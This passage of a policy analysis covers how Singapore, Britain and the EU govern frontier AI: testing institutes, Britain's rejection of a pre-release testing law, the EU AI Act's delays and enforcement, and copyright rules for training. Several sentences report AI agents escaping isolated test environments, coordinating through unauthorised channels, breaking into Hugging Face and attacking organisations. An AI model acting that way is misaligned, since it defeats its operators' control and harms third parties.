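Ministers sounded more worried from September. Josephine Teo, the digital development minister, compared AI with civil aviation, where thousands of standards and regulations keep passengers safe, and wrote that AI would need "similar set-ups" in time (Lee, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*, 2026). On 2 October she called AI companies' existing safeguards insufficient, partly because malicious users can turn to openly available models (CNA, *Existing safeguards by AI companies insufficient as models grow more capable*, 2026). Days later she said the government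 was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses of AI (CNA, *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*, 2026). In parliament on 4 November her colleague Jasmin Lau said Singapore was working with industry, regulators and foreign partners to develop safeguards and standards for AI agents (AsiaOne, *'Who answers for AI agents?'*, 2026).

None of this is a proposal for binding rules on frontier developers. Even a law on high-risk uses might mainly bind the hospitals, employers and banks that deploy AI.

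### Convening, testing and signing

Singapore has been much more active abroad. In 2025 it brought together more than 100 experts from around the world, including American and Chinese researchers, who wrote the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. The document sorts research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after deployment. Its premise is that competitors can share safety work, much as rival aircraft makers share safety information. Yang notes in *Transnational AI Ethics and Singapore’s Position in International Ethical Fragmentation* that the document excludes policy research, and argues that this leaves a gap because culture and politics shape what people count as a risk. The exclusion probably also made it easier for American and Chinese researchers to sign the same text. The Consensus can guide laboratories and funders,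 but it places no obligations on governments.

Singapore's AISI also led joint tests with other members of the international network of institutes. One exercise, with results published in 2025, tested language models in ten languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, to see whether safeguards worked outside English. A later exercise covered AI agents. Both were mainly meant to test the evaluation methods themselves. Institutes that will one day have to trust each other's results need this work, and Singapore is well placed to lead it as a small country with several official languages. But the exercises gave no institute the power to delay a model's release.

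Prime Minister Lawrence Wong went further politically by signing the September 2026 call, but its demand for testing is addressed to companies, and it does not commit Singapore to pass a law. Six days after the call was published, CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026) reported that the foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, had told the United Nations that countries need common rules, testing standards and potentially a new international institution.

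### Does Singapore gain while others pay?

One criticism is that Singapore attracts AI business with loose rules and leaves others to bear the harm. This is fairly convincing for copyright. Tong told parliament that the exception would support the growth of Singapore's AI industry, so the government did seek an advantage. Some of the harm falls on foreigners, because Singapore protects works from nearly every country but also applies section 244 to them. A Paris publisher that has opted out under EU law still has no claim in Singapore if a developer there meets the section's conditions. Stephens, in *Singapore Inhibits Rightsholders Ability to Use Contracts*, argues that AI developers profit while owners lose the power to refuse.

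It is harder to show that Singapore gained much. Some writers have called the country a "safe harbour" for AI development, and the Singapore Academy of Law found support for this in the exception's coverage of foreign works. But it named no model that a developer trained in Singapore because of the law. It also noted that a developer probably can't use section 244 as a defence in a foreign court, and that the section does not protect a developer whose finished model produces infringing text or images. In 2021 there was no shared rule on training data for Singapore to weaken, although the EU had already chosen an opt-out. Singapore's law shifted costs onto authors but did not directly weaken any agreement on frontier safety.

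On safety, the evidence better supports the more generous reading. Singapore trains few if any frontier models, and recent versions of its best-known public model family, SEA-LION, adapt foreign open-weight models to Southeast Asian languages. A domestic testing law would therefore apply to few local developers. It could also cover foreign models sold in Singapore, but developers might withhold models from such a small market. Singapore also depends on foreign suppliers, as its ministry recognises. When an MP asked in July how the country would keep access to frontier models after a US order had barred foreigners from Anthropic's best ones, MDDI (2026) answered that export controls and geopolitics would continue to shape access, and that Singapore would use several providers. CNA's *Singapore to safeguard access to critical AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that the United States also introduced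 licensing requirements in November for advanced chips sold to Singapore. Given this dependence, Singapore can probably do more by improving tests that larger states might require than by passing a strict law on its own.

Singapore's small size only partly excuses its reliance on voluntary rules, though. It already applies online safety codes to global social media platforms, and they still operate there. Without running a full testing regime, it could require that any frontier model sold in Singapore come with the results of an independent evaluation, and accept one that the developer had already carried out for a larger market. This would mean little extra work for most leading developers. If larger markets made such evaluations compulsory and Singapore still left them voluntary, it would start to look as if Singapore had signed the call to benefit from other countries' rules without helping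 to enforce them.

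## The United Kingdom: from summit host to refusing a frontier AI law

Britain did more than any other government to start the cooperation that Singapore's officials have since helped to continue. It convened the Bletchley summit in November 2023 and set up the first public institute to test frontier models. Yet in early December 2026 it still had no law on those models. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said he did not want one because it could lead to Britain losing access to models built abroad.

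### From Bletchley to Paris

Britain championed AI summits but never moved quickly to legislate. Shortly before Bletchley, the Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said his government would not rush to regulate a technology that nobody yet fully understood. The government relied on the new institute to learn what the models could do, and on companies to volunteer their models for testing by the institute.

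In February 2025, Keir Starmer's Labour government declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit (a separate text from the Paris declaration of November 2026). The United States also refused, while about 60 countries and organisations signed, including France, China, India and Japan. A British spokesperson said the government agreed with much of the text but thought it lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't say enough about the harder questions of national security. Downing Street denied that it was following the United States.

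Britain's objection that the declaration was too weak on security was reasonable, because the declaration was mostly a statement of broad principles. It set no limits on developers, so Britain's refusal to sign did not undercut any rules. But Britain also did not pass a stronger law at home, which it could have done to address its concerns about security.

Three days after the summit closed, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute continued its work on dangerous abilities. In *Artificial intelligence update*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), told Parliament about one of its results: since late 2024, the cyber tasks that frontier models can be relied on to finish have become twice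 as long every five months.

### The bill that never came

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. That July, the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for legislation, repeated the aim in vaguer words. In February 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* still described a narrow frontier bill as expected within weeks. The same month, the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill to stay in step with the Trump administration. The bill never appeared, and a proposed law on testing models before release lapsed in 2026.

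The government also abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had been responsible for AI. By September 2026 Narayan was speaking for the Cabinet Office, while science and innovation had moved to Reynolds's business department. The reorganisation may not have changed the policy, but it probably didn't help a bill that had already been delayed for two years.

Meanwhile the case for legislation grew stronger. Over the summer OpenAI, Anthropic and the AISI reported that AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended. In one case, Narayan told Parliament, an agent used a previously unknown vulnerability to break out of an isolated test environment. In another, hundreds of agents coordinated over several days through channels they were not meant to have. All of these incidents happened in testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately lowered,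 and Narayan thought existing security practices and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them. He responded with guidance and funding, including £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and one to respond to incidents involving agents.

*An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that members of the House of Lords called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems. On 14 September, Parliament's human rights committee asked for a broad AI bill and a single independent oversight body. OpenAI backed binding British requirements for the few organisations building the most capable models. A government spokesperson conceded that ministers "should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient", but announced no bill, according to *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*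 (Business Quarter, 2026).

In October Narayan went a little further, saying in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), "We will legislate wherever necessary." He also told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, though no British law required them to withhold one.

### What the Commons committee found missing

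On 18 November MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the most detailed official account of what British law lacks. The report identified ten gaps.

UK law does not define which harms and levels of risk are acceptable. Developers do not have to produce evidence that a model is safe before releasing it, or have their claims independently verified. The government has no statutory power to obtain a model for testing, companies need not report incidents, and whistleblowers have too little protection, all of which limits what the state can find out. The committee also found insufficient controls on training, containment and internal use before release, and it wanted stronger safeguards for releases that cannot be reversed, such as open-weight models. No authority has adequate powers to restrict or halt a deployment, and people harmed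 by AI have inadequate means of redress.

The committee called for a statutory regulator able to halt models. The AISI cannot halt them, because it is not a regulator and works through voluntary cooperation. If its testers conclude that a new model would give real help to someone making a biological weapon, while the developer believes its safeguards are good enough, the institute can argue and warn ministers, but the developer can still release the model.

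The MPs thought a regulator alone would not be enough, so they also proposed a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models and an international convention. They did not accept that safety rules must come at the expense of growth. They argued that businesses and the public will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it, and that the summer's incidents had damaged that trust. Seven of the committee's eleven members belong to the governing party, so ministers cannot dismiss the report as the opposition's work.

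### Reynolds's argument

Reynolds, who oversees the department that the committee scrutinises, spoke on a BBC television programme less than three weeks after the committee reported.

1. Companies develop the most advanced models first in the United States and then, after a time lag, in China, according to the account by Faisal (2026), in *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*.
2. If Britain imposed legal requirements on these models, it might lose access to them.
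3. Losing them would do more harm than the law did good, so independent testing before release should not become a legal duty.
4. No single country can therefore pass such a law on its own.

He added that much of the race was between the US and China, and that having rules but nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quoted him as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law.

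Reynolds made his remarks at the end of a week in which others had pressed for more action. In *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*, Constantin (2026) noted that Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, had called for testing before release to become the norm, and that King Charles had hosted a summit that produced the Dumfries House Principles. Testing could become the norm without a law, so Metreweli and Reynolds may disagree less than the timing suggests.

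The first step is mostly right. The committee also said that firms based in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. But a country can regulate what a company sells there without controlling where the company builds it. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Britain already has a market-access rule of this kind for medicines, which need approval before sale even if a foreign company makes them.

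Byrne answers the claim that there is nobody to regulate, but not the second step of the argument, because a company can refuse the terms and stay away.

### Have developers withheld models because of regulation?

Companies have delayed or withheld AI models in the EU and UK, though not often and seldom because of AI safety rules. The best evidence comes from a study of 375 large language models by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Euronews (2026) reported that regulation was the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases.

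That supports Reynolds's general point that rules can reduce access. But *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) attributes most of the regulatory delays to data protection law and finds no strong evidence that the EU AI Act caused any in the period it covers. This only partly helps the case for a British law, because the Act's duties on general-purpose models began only in August 2025 and had had little time to cause delays.

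The losses were also smaller than they look from the percentages. Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The EU waited 71 days for the web app of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus while the model ranked first, but European developers could use it through its programming interface as soon as Americans could. Meta accounted for an unusually large share of the delayed and withheld releases, with about 26% of its releases affected in the EU and 15% in the UK. Delays generally became less common over time, perhaps because companies had built legal departments that could handle foreign rules.

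Whether Britain would lose access under a testing law therefore depends heavily on what the law requires. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, warns that companies may leave the UK market if Britain imposes requirements they do not already meet. The EU's larger market gives it a better chance of changing how developers behave everywhere. The study recommends that Britain align its rules with the EU's and with existing international commitments, which would make leaving less attractive.

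A developer may already have paid an independent laboratory to test its new model for another large market. If Britain accepted the results, the extra work might be a few days of paperwork. If Britain insisted on its own eight-week test before release, the developer would have to delay its launch worldwide or, more probably, launch in Britain two months late. That delay could matter a good deal to a hospital trying to repair its software before attackers use the new model against it. The government's pilots with frontier AI have helped to find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in its systems, so Reynolds is right that losing access would harm security. This is a strong reason to oppose a separate eight-week test, but it gives little reason to oppose a few days of paperwork.

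Britain could also lose access to frontier models even if it passes no frontier AI law. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a growing tendency to restrict model releases on security grounds, and a US order in June 2026 had already barred foreigners from Anthropic's best models for a few weeks. A British law that annoyed Washington might make another such order more likely.

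### Does the institute's early access depend on goodwill?

Officials fear that the AISI could lose its early access to American tools if the government creates a regulator, according to a Guardian report that Constantin cited. The committee agreed that the institute depends on voluntary cooperation. In October the government said the AISI had begun evaluating the latest models after work with developers and the US government. The institute may therefore need goodwill from Washington as well as from the companies.

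This access is worth protecting. The AISI found that two OpenAI tools had beaten its hardest hacking test in five hours, and a government would want to know about such a result as early as possible. If developers came to see the institute as an inspector gathering evidence for penalties, they might share less information with it or share it later.

But the same dependence is a good reason to put access into law. A company that cooperates voluntarily can stop when it has something to hide, and the institute's staff may hesitate to publish a harsh finding about a company whose cooperation they will need again. A statute could make access a condition of selling in Britain, so a developer that refused would lose its British customers. Parliament could also give enforcement to a separate body and leave the AISI to do research, though that wouldn't remove the fear entirely, because the two would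 presumably share some findings. OpenAI's support for binding British rules suggests that at least one major developer would not leave Britain merely because it was regulated, though a company may support a law in principle and still fight over the details.

### Can one country legislate alone?

The last step of Reynolds's argument is wrong if taken literally, because the EU and California already place duties on frontier developers and Japan is drafting a bill. But the EU is not one country, and both it and California have more power over American developers than Britain does. Japan is a closer comparison because it too depends mainly on foreign models, and existing foreign rules made its government more willing to propose a law.

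Narayan made a better version of the claim in September, when he said that no country could address these risks alone. A British law would not stop a developer in California from training a dangerous model, and it could not recall an open-weight model released in China. A national law would therefore be incomplete, but it could still be useful. It could require incident reports from companies that serve British customers, or let a regulator suspend a commercial service that had become dangerous.

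The argument also applies to almost every other country. Canada, South Korea, Australia and most EU members could say, at least as truthfully as Britain, that others build the leading models and that they might lose access if they passed a strict law. If they all accepted this reasoning, only the United States and China would be left to regulate, and Reynolds himself describes those two as rivals in a race. Each government's caution would be understandable, but developers would face no common rule.

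Reynolds's public rejection of a legal duty to test brings Britain closer to undercutting than its failure to sign the September call for mandatory testing did. He justified it by a national advantage, keeping Britain's access to the models. He has not exempted developers from any existing rule, so the charge of undercutting is weaker than it would be against a government that repealed one. But Britain would benefit if other countries' laws made models safer, while avoiding the risk that a developer would withhold a model in response to a British law.

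### The October clause

On 19 October, seven weeks before Reynolds spoke, the same government had sought some authority over foreign AI companies by tabling an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill strengthens the cyber defences of critical services such as health, energy and transport. In the opinion article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Elle Smith (2026) wrote that the amendment would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, require developers to test their models and impose sanctions on those that refused.

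The government described a narrower purpose, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* summarised as learning how AI-related cyber incidents happen and preventing them from recurring. The two accounts are compatible because, as Smith explained, a developer could fall within the bill as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre used its model. The clause could therefore reach a company in San Francisco, but through its role in British infrastructure. A model that no essential service used would probably fall outside the clause.

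Smith objected that the government had introduced such a broad power at the last substantive stage for amendments, and expected 26 October to be Parliament's only real chance to examine it. The complaint is fair, and the power's breadth is also a reason not to count the clause as a frontier AI law. Ministers planned to consult industry and set out further rules in secondary legislation, and developers would not know what they had to do until then.

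Still, the clause is hard to reconcile with Reynolds's remark about rules with nobody to regulate. The government evidently thought in October that it could regulate foreign developers when their models affected British infrastructure. Its position is more consistent if it wants powers to use after a serious incident, or if it expects one, but doesn't want a standing duty to test every frontier model before release.

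### The plan for a G20 agreement

Andy Burnham's government says it wants countries to act together on AI, which is the obvious remedy if none can act alone. Burnham told the Labour conference in autumn 2026 that he would put AI "centre stage" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and follow this with a new global code (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). The committee has asked for evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention in 2027. A convention could bind the states that joined it, which a code might not do.

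The G20's clear advantage over a coalition of friendly states is that it includes both the United States and China. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain needs both countries on board. But the G20 works by consensus, so either country could block an agreement or reduce it to generalities.

Because Britain has no frontier AI law, ministers could say that they have no national model to defend and are free to broker a compromise. Other governments might reply that Britain is asking them to accept duties it has declined to impose itself. Even after a binding agreement, Parliament would have to legislate, since treaties do not change domestic law in Britain until it does. To carry out a treaty that required testing, Britain would need much the same kind of law that Reynolds rejected, though it would have less fear of losing access if every large market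 had the same rule.

### Copyright and models trained abroad

Britain's copyright law is stricter than Japan's or Singapore's. Its text and data mining exception covers only non-commercial research, so a company that trains a commercial model in Britain generally needs permission for the protected works it copies. In December 2024 the government proposed a wider exception that would let owners opt out, similar to the EU's. Musicians, authors and publishers campaigned against it, and ministers were still treating the old restriction as law in autumn 2026.

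Narayan used copyright law as an argument against an AI bill. At the Labour conference he said Britain had effectively banned superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, partly because copyright made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there, so he was not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, said this overstated the position. Developers may train on their own material or on works they have licensed. If they copy without permission, they normally risk a civil claim from the owners, not a criminal prosecution. Copyright law makes training in Britain expensive, but it doesn't require developers to test their models for dangerous abilities.

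It also does little about models that companies train elsewhere. In November 2025 the High Court held that bringing Stability AI's finished image generator, Stable Diffusion, into Britain did not infringe Getty Images' copyright. Getty had already dropped its claim over the model's training. The court accepted that an intangible model could in principle count as an "article" under the law on importing infringing copies, but found that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because it did not store or reproduce Getty's pictures. Getty won only a limited trade mark claim over watermarks that appeared in some generated images. In December the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the copyright point.

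The court did not decide whether training on Getty's pictures would have been lawful in Britain. If its ruling stands, a developer can train a model in Japan or Singapore without British owners' permission and then sell it in Britain, as long as the model does not contain copies of their works. A competitor that trains in Britain must pay for licences or risk a lawsuit. Friendly states' looser rules thus undercut Britain's copyright protection. Parliament could narrow the gap by relaxing the rules on training in Britain, or by attaching copyright conditions to all models sold there, wherever they were trained.

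## The European Union: delaying and narrowing its own AI Act

The EU sets copyright conditions for AI models sold in its market, wherever they were trained, and binding safety duties for the most capable ones. No other allied government has as broad an AI law. Yet in 2023, before the law passed, the EU's three largest members tried to remove the duties on models, and in 2026 the EU postponed its rules on high-risk uses of AI by a year or more. As of early December 2026, the duties on models are in force, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, is deciding whether to open its first formal investigations under them.

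### What the Act requires

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. It bans some practices, such as social scoring, and puts heavy duties on companies that provide "high-risk" systems. They must manage risks, check their training data, keep logs, make human oversight possible and complete a conformity assessment before selling. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives the examples of software that sorts job applications and the AI in a surgical robot. The software is high-risk because of what employers use it for, and the robot's AI is high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that the EU already regulates.

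The Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament added a separate chapter on general-purpose models to the Commission's 2021 proposal. Under it, every provider must document its model, give information about it to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, though open-source developers are exempt from some of these requirements.

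A model that crosses the threshold of 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if it is comparably capable. Providers of systemic-risk models must test them (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. They don't need the Commission's approval before release.

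Because the Act is a market-access rule, a provider from outside the EU has the same duties and must also appoint a representative there.

### The attempt to remove the duties on models

By autumn 2023 negotiators were close to agreeing on binding duties for foundation models, as they then called general-purpose models, with stricter duties for the most powerful. In November France, Germany and Italy objected and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" in a joint paper. Developers would publish model cards describing what their models could do and where they failed, and a public body could check the cards. There would be no penalties at first, though the EU could introduce some later if developers repeatedly broke the code. The three governments argued that the danger lies in how people apply AI and not in the models themselves, so the law should regulate applications.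 Less than three weeks earlier they had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration's warning about the most capable models.

The European companies with the most to gain were Mistral, a Paris developer founded that April, and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, which had just announced more than $500 million in funding from backers including Bosch and SAP. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral and held shares in it, campaigned against the duties. American developers would also have gained, and more of their models would have fallen under the stricter duties. After Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft in February 2024, some members of the European Parliament asked whether France had been defending a European champion or an American company's partner.

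The December 2023 deal kept binding duties at two levels, with fines for breaches. But codes of practice became the main way for developers to show compliance, and the threshold of 10^25 operations was so high that it covered only perhaps one or two American models at the time and no European ones. Days later, President Macron still complained that Europe risked regulating things it would no longer produce.

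This was attempted undercutting because the EU was negotiating a real restriction, its effects would reach beyond the three countries, and at least France openly wanted an advantage for its own industry. The attempt mostly failed, partly because of how the EU makes law. Parliament had to agree to the text and refused to drop the duties. Blocking a law in the Council takes at least four states, however large they are, so the three would have needed another. Under a consensus rule like the G20's, any one of them could have blocked the law alone.

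### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission proposed amending the Act on 19 November 2025, fifteen months after it entered into force. Under the proposal, the high-risk rules would have started some months after the Commission confirmed that technical standards were ready, with a final deadline in case they never were. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates. According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, they had expected to finish in late April 2026 but disagreed over the list of regulated products and did not reach a deal until 7 May.

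The European Parliament adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) on 16 June, and the Council adopted it on 29 June. It took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the AI Act's high-risk rules would have begun to apply.

| Rule | Original date | Date after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
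| Machine-readable marking of AI output, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on "nudifier" apps and AI-made child abuse material | none | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |

Some products will remain exempt after the delay ends. If a company has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the rules apply, it may keep selling the same model with no new obligations, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A firm that launches a CV-sorting program in November 2027 can sell that version to employers for years, while a competitor that launches in January 2028 must meet every requirement. Software firms change their products often, so many will lose the exemption fairly soon. But the rule gives them a reason to launch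 early and then avoid significant design changes.

The omnibus also narrowed the Act. AI that only assists users or improves a product's performance no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Lawmakers moved machinery out of the Act's main regime, and its makers will instead follow AI requirements that the Commission must add to the machinery law by August 2028. Lawmakers also extended some concessions for small firms to medium-sized ones. Since February 2025, companies had had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they need only take measures to support such learning. Because of this change, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, is not quite right to state that the EU rolled back nothing already in force.

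Some changes made the Act stricter. The new ban covers systems intended to make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It also covers general image generators if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The omnibus also gave the Commission's AI Office sole charge of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. White & Case's *EU agrees Digital Omnibus deal to simplify AI rules* notes that Parliament kept a duty the Commission had proposed to abolish, which requires providers to register their systems in a public database even if they consider them exempt from the high-risk rules.

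### Why the EU delayed

The official reason is that the technical standards were late. A company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the Act. Without one, it has to work out for itself what a phrase like "appropriate accuracy" means. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026, records that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

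Governments were late as well. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission who their contact point for enforcement was, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). Because of these failures, the August 2026 start would have been messy whatever anyone's motives were.

But missing standards explain only the delay, not why lawmakers took machinery out of the Act's main regime or narrowed the definition of a safety component. Their absence also didn't stop the EU from enforcing the duties on general-purpose models on schedule. The Commission has not requested standards for those duties, and developers rely on a code of practice instead. A similar stopgap code would have been harder to write for high-risk systems, which come from thousands of companies in very different industries, but the EU could have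 tried one for a few of the most sensitive uses.

Industry lobbying probably explains more of the narrowing. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in both the high-risk rules and the duties on general-purpose models. A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause, but four months later the Commission proposed one for the high-risk rules only. Lobbying seems to have worked where late standards gave the Commission a respectable reason to yield.

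Politicians openly cited competitiveness as a reason for the changes. Arba Kokalari, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, said in a statement carried by PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* that Europe needed to promote innovation and make it easier to build AI. The omnibus probably does little to achieve this. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes were "more cosmetic than real", so the EU had mainly gained time.

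The United States was also threatening tariffs over European digital rules, but the content of the omnibus is weak evidence that this pressure determined the outcome. American frontier developers had the most to gain from lighter obligations on general-purpose models, and the omnibus left those obligations in place. US pressure may still have affected the timing, or made officials more willing to listen to European companies that also wanted lighter rules.

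### The code of practice and the first four months of enforcement

Independent experts drafted the code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. It is far more detailed than the Act and has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to systemic-risk models. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses one commitment, under which developers decide who in the company oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance that the arrangements work. Developers must also give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

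The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, Aleph Alpha and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the list. Companies that don't sign must still show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Signatories aren't presumed to comply, as they would be if they followed a harmonised standard.

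Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order a provider to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. It can fine a large provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission can also fine companies for misleading answers or for refusing access to a model, and that it will usually hold a structured dialogue before issuing an order. A company can offer commitments during that dialogue, and the Commission may then make them binding.

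The staff is small for such large powers. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about their safety duties. Technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv, in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, that the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Many had published only thin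 summaries of their training data, or none.

The harder cases concern AI agents that escaped from tests. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and Anthropic reported that Claude had attacked three organisations. In early September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also used an Austrian wiki as a message board. The Act requires incident reports "without undue delay". The Commission said it had received one about the wiki but would not say when. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said providers should "get their house in order" and mentioned recalls as a last resort.

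In October the Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. By late November it had asked for more, including the number of incidents and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission said it had so far only sent requests and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

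The Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. However, its article on systemic risk requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure to do that. If the exemption applies, even the strictest law among friendly states will do little to restrict what a developer does with a model before selling it, which is much the same gap as in Japan's planned bill.

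Verification is another weakness. In an open letter to EU leaders that Uuk describes, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers warned that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to check providers' claims about compute and test results. With 36 evaluators, the AI Office will struggle to check these for more than a few models at a time.

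Still, the Commission does not appear to be letting the law lapse so far. It used its powers within a month and has kept questioning two of the most powerful American developers, but it has not yet fined anyone or ordered a change to a model.

### The copyright opt-out and models trained elsewhere

The EU's 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for data mining. The first lets research organisations and cultural institutions copy works to mine them for scientific research, even if the owners object, provided they have lawful access. The second covers commercial mining, but owners can opt out. For material that is publicly available online, they should do so in machine-readable form so that crawlers can detect it.

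The directive applies only to copying inside the EU, and most leading developers train elsewhere. The AI Act tries to reach them by requiring any provider selling a general-purpose model in the EU to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting opt-outs. In the Act's recitals, which explain the law but can't create duties on their own, lawmakers wrote that this requirement applies wherever the training took place, so that no provider gains an advantage in the EU through "lower copyright standards". This is one of the clearest attempts in any AI law to prevent undercutting by other countries.

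Suppose a newspaper in Lyon puts its articles online for anyone to read, with a machine-readable notice reserving its rights. A developer copies 300,000 of them in Japan, trains a model there with 5 × 10^25 operations and sells access to it in France. If the developer had trained the model in France, it would have needed a licence. Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act probably allows the copying and gives owners no opt-out. French copyright law doesn't apply to copies made in Japan, so the newspaper has no claim in France over the training itself.

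Once the developer sells the model in France, the AI Act applies. The developer needs an EU representative, a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. Because of the compute it used, it must also meet the systemic-risk duties. It's less clear whether ignoring the newspaper's notice broke the Act. The developer can argue that a policy for complying with EU copyright law need only cover copying that EU law governs, and that no such copying took place. The Commission can reply that the duty to respect opt-outs would then have almost no effect on developers who train abroad, as most do. The question is unsettled. The Commission's reading fits the purpose of the rule better, but the developer's fits the wording of the directive.

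The case against the developer is easier if it signed the code's copyright chapter. Signatories promise that their crawlers will follow robots.txt files and similar signals, with no exception for crawlers that run outside the EU.

The newspaper would gain little from winning this argument. It can complain to the AI Office, which may investigate and fine the developer, but the fine would not go to the newspaper. It might not learn that the developer used its articles, because under the Commission's template for the public summary, large developers are asked to list only the most heavily scraped tenth of web domains. The newspaper could sue in France if the model reproduced its articles for French users.

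It might also argue that the model itself contains copies. The English High Court rejected that argument in the Getty Images case, but a week later a Munich court accepted a similar one against OpenAI, finding that a model which had memorised song lyrics contained copies of them. A French court could follow either ruling.

The Japanese developer therefore keeps some of its advantage. It paid nothing for the articles, though it runs some risk of being fined and of being sued over what its model produces. European publishers are better protected than British ones, since Britain puts no copyright conditions on models trained abroad. But the rule only narrows the gap between Japanese and European law, and it depends on the Commission's willingness to fine a company for copying that was legal where it happened.

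### Is a delay by the strictest regulator worse than inaction elsewhere?

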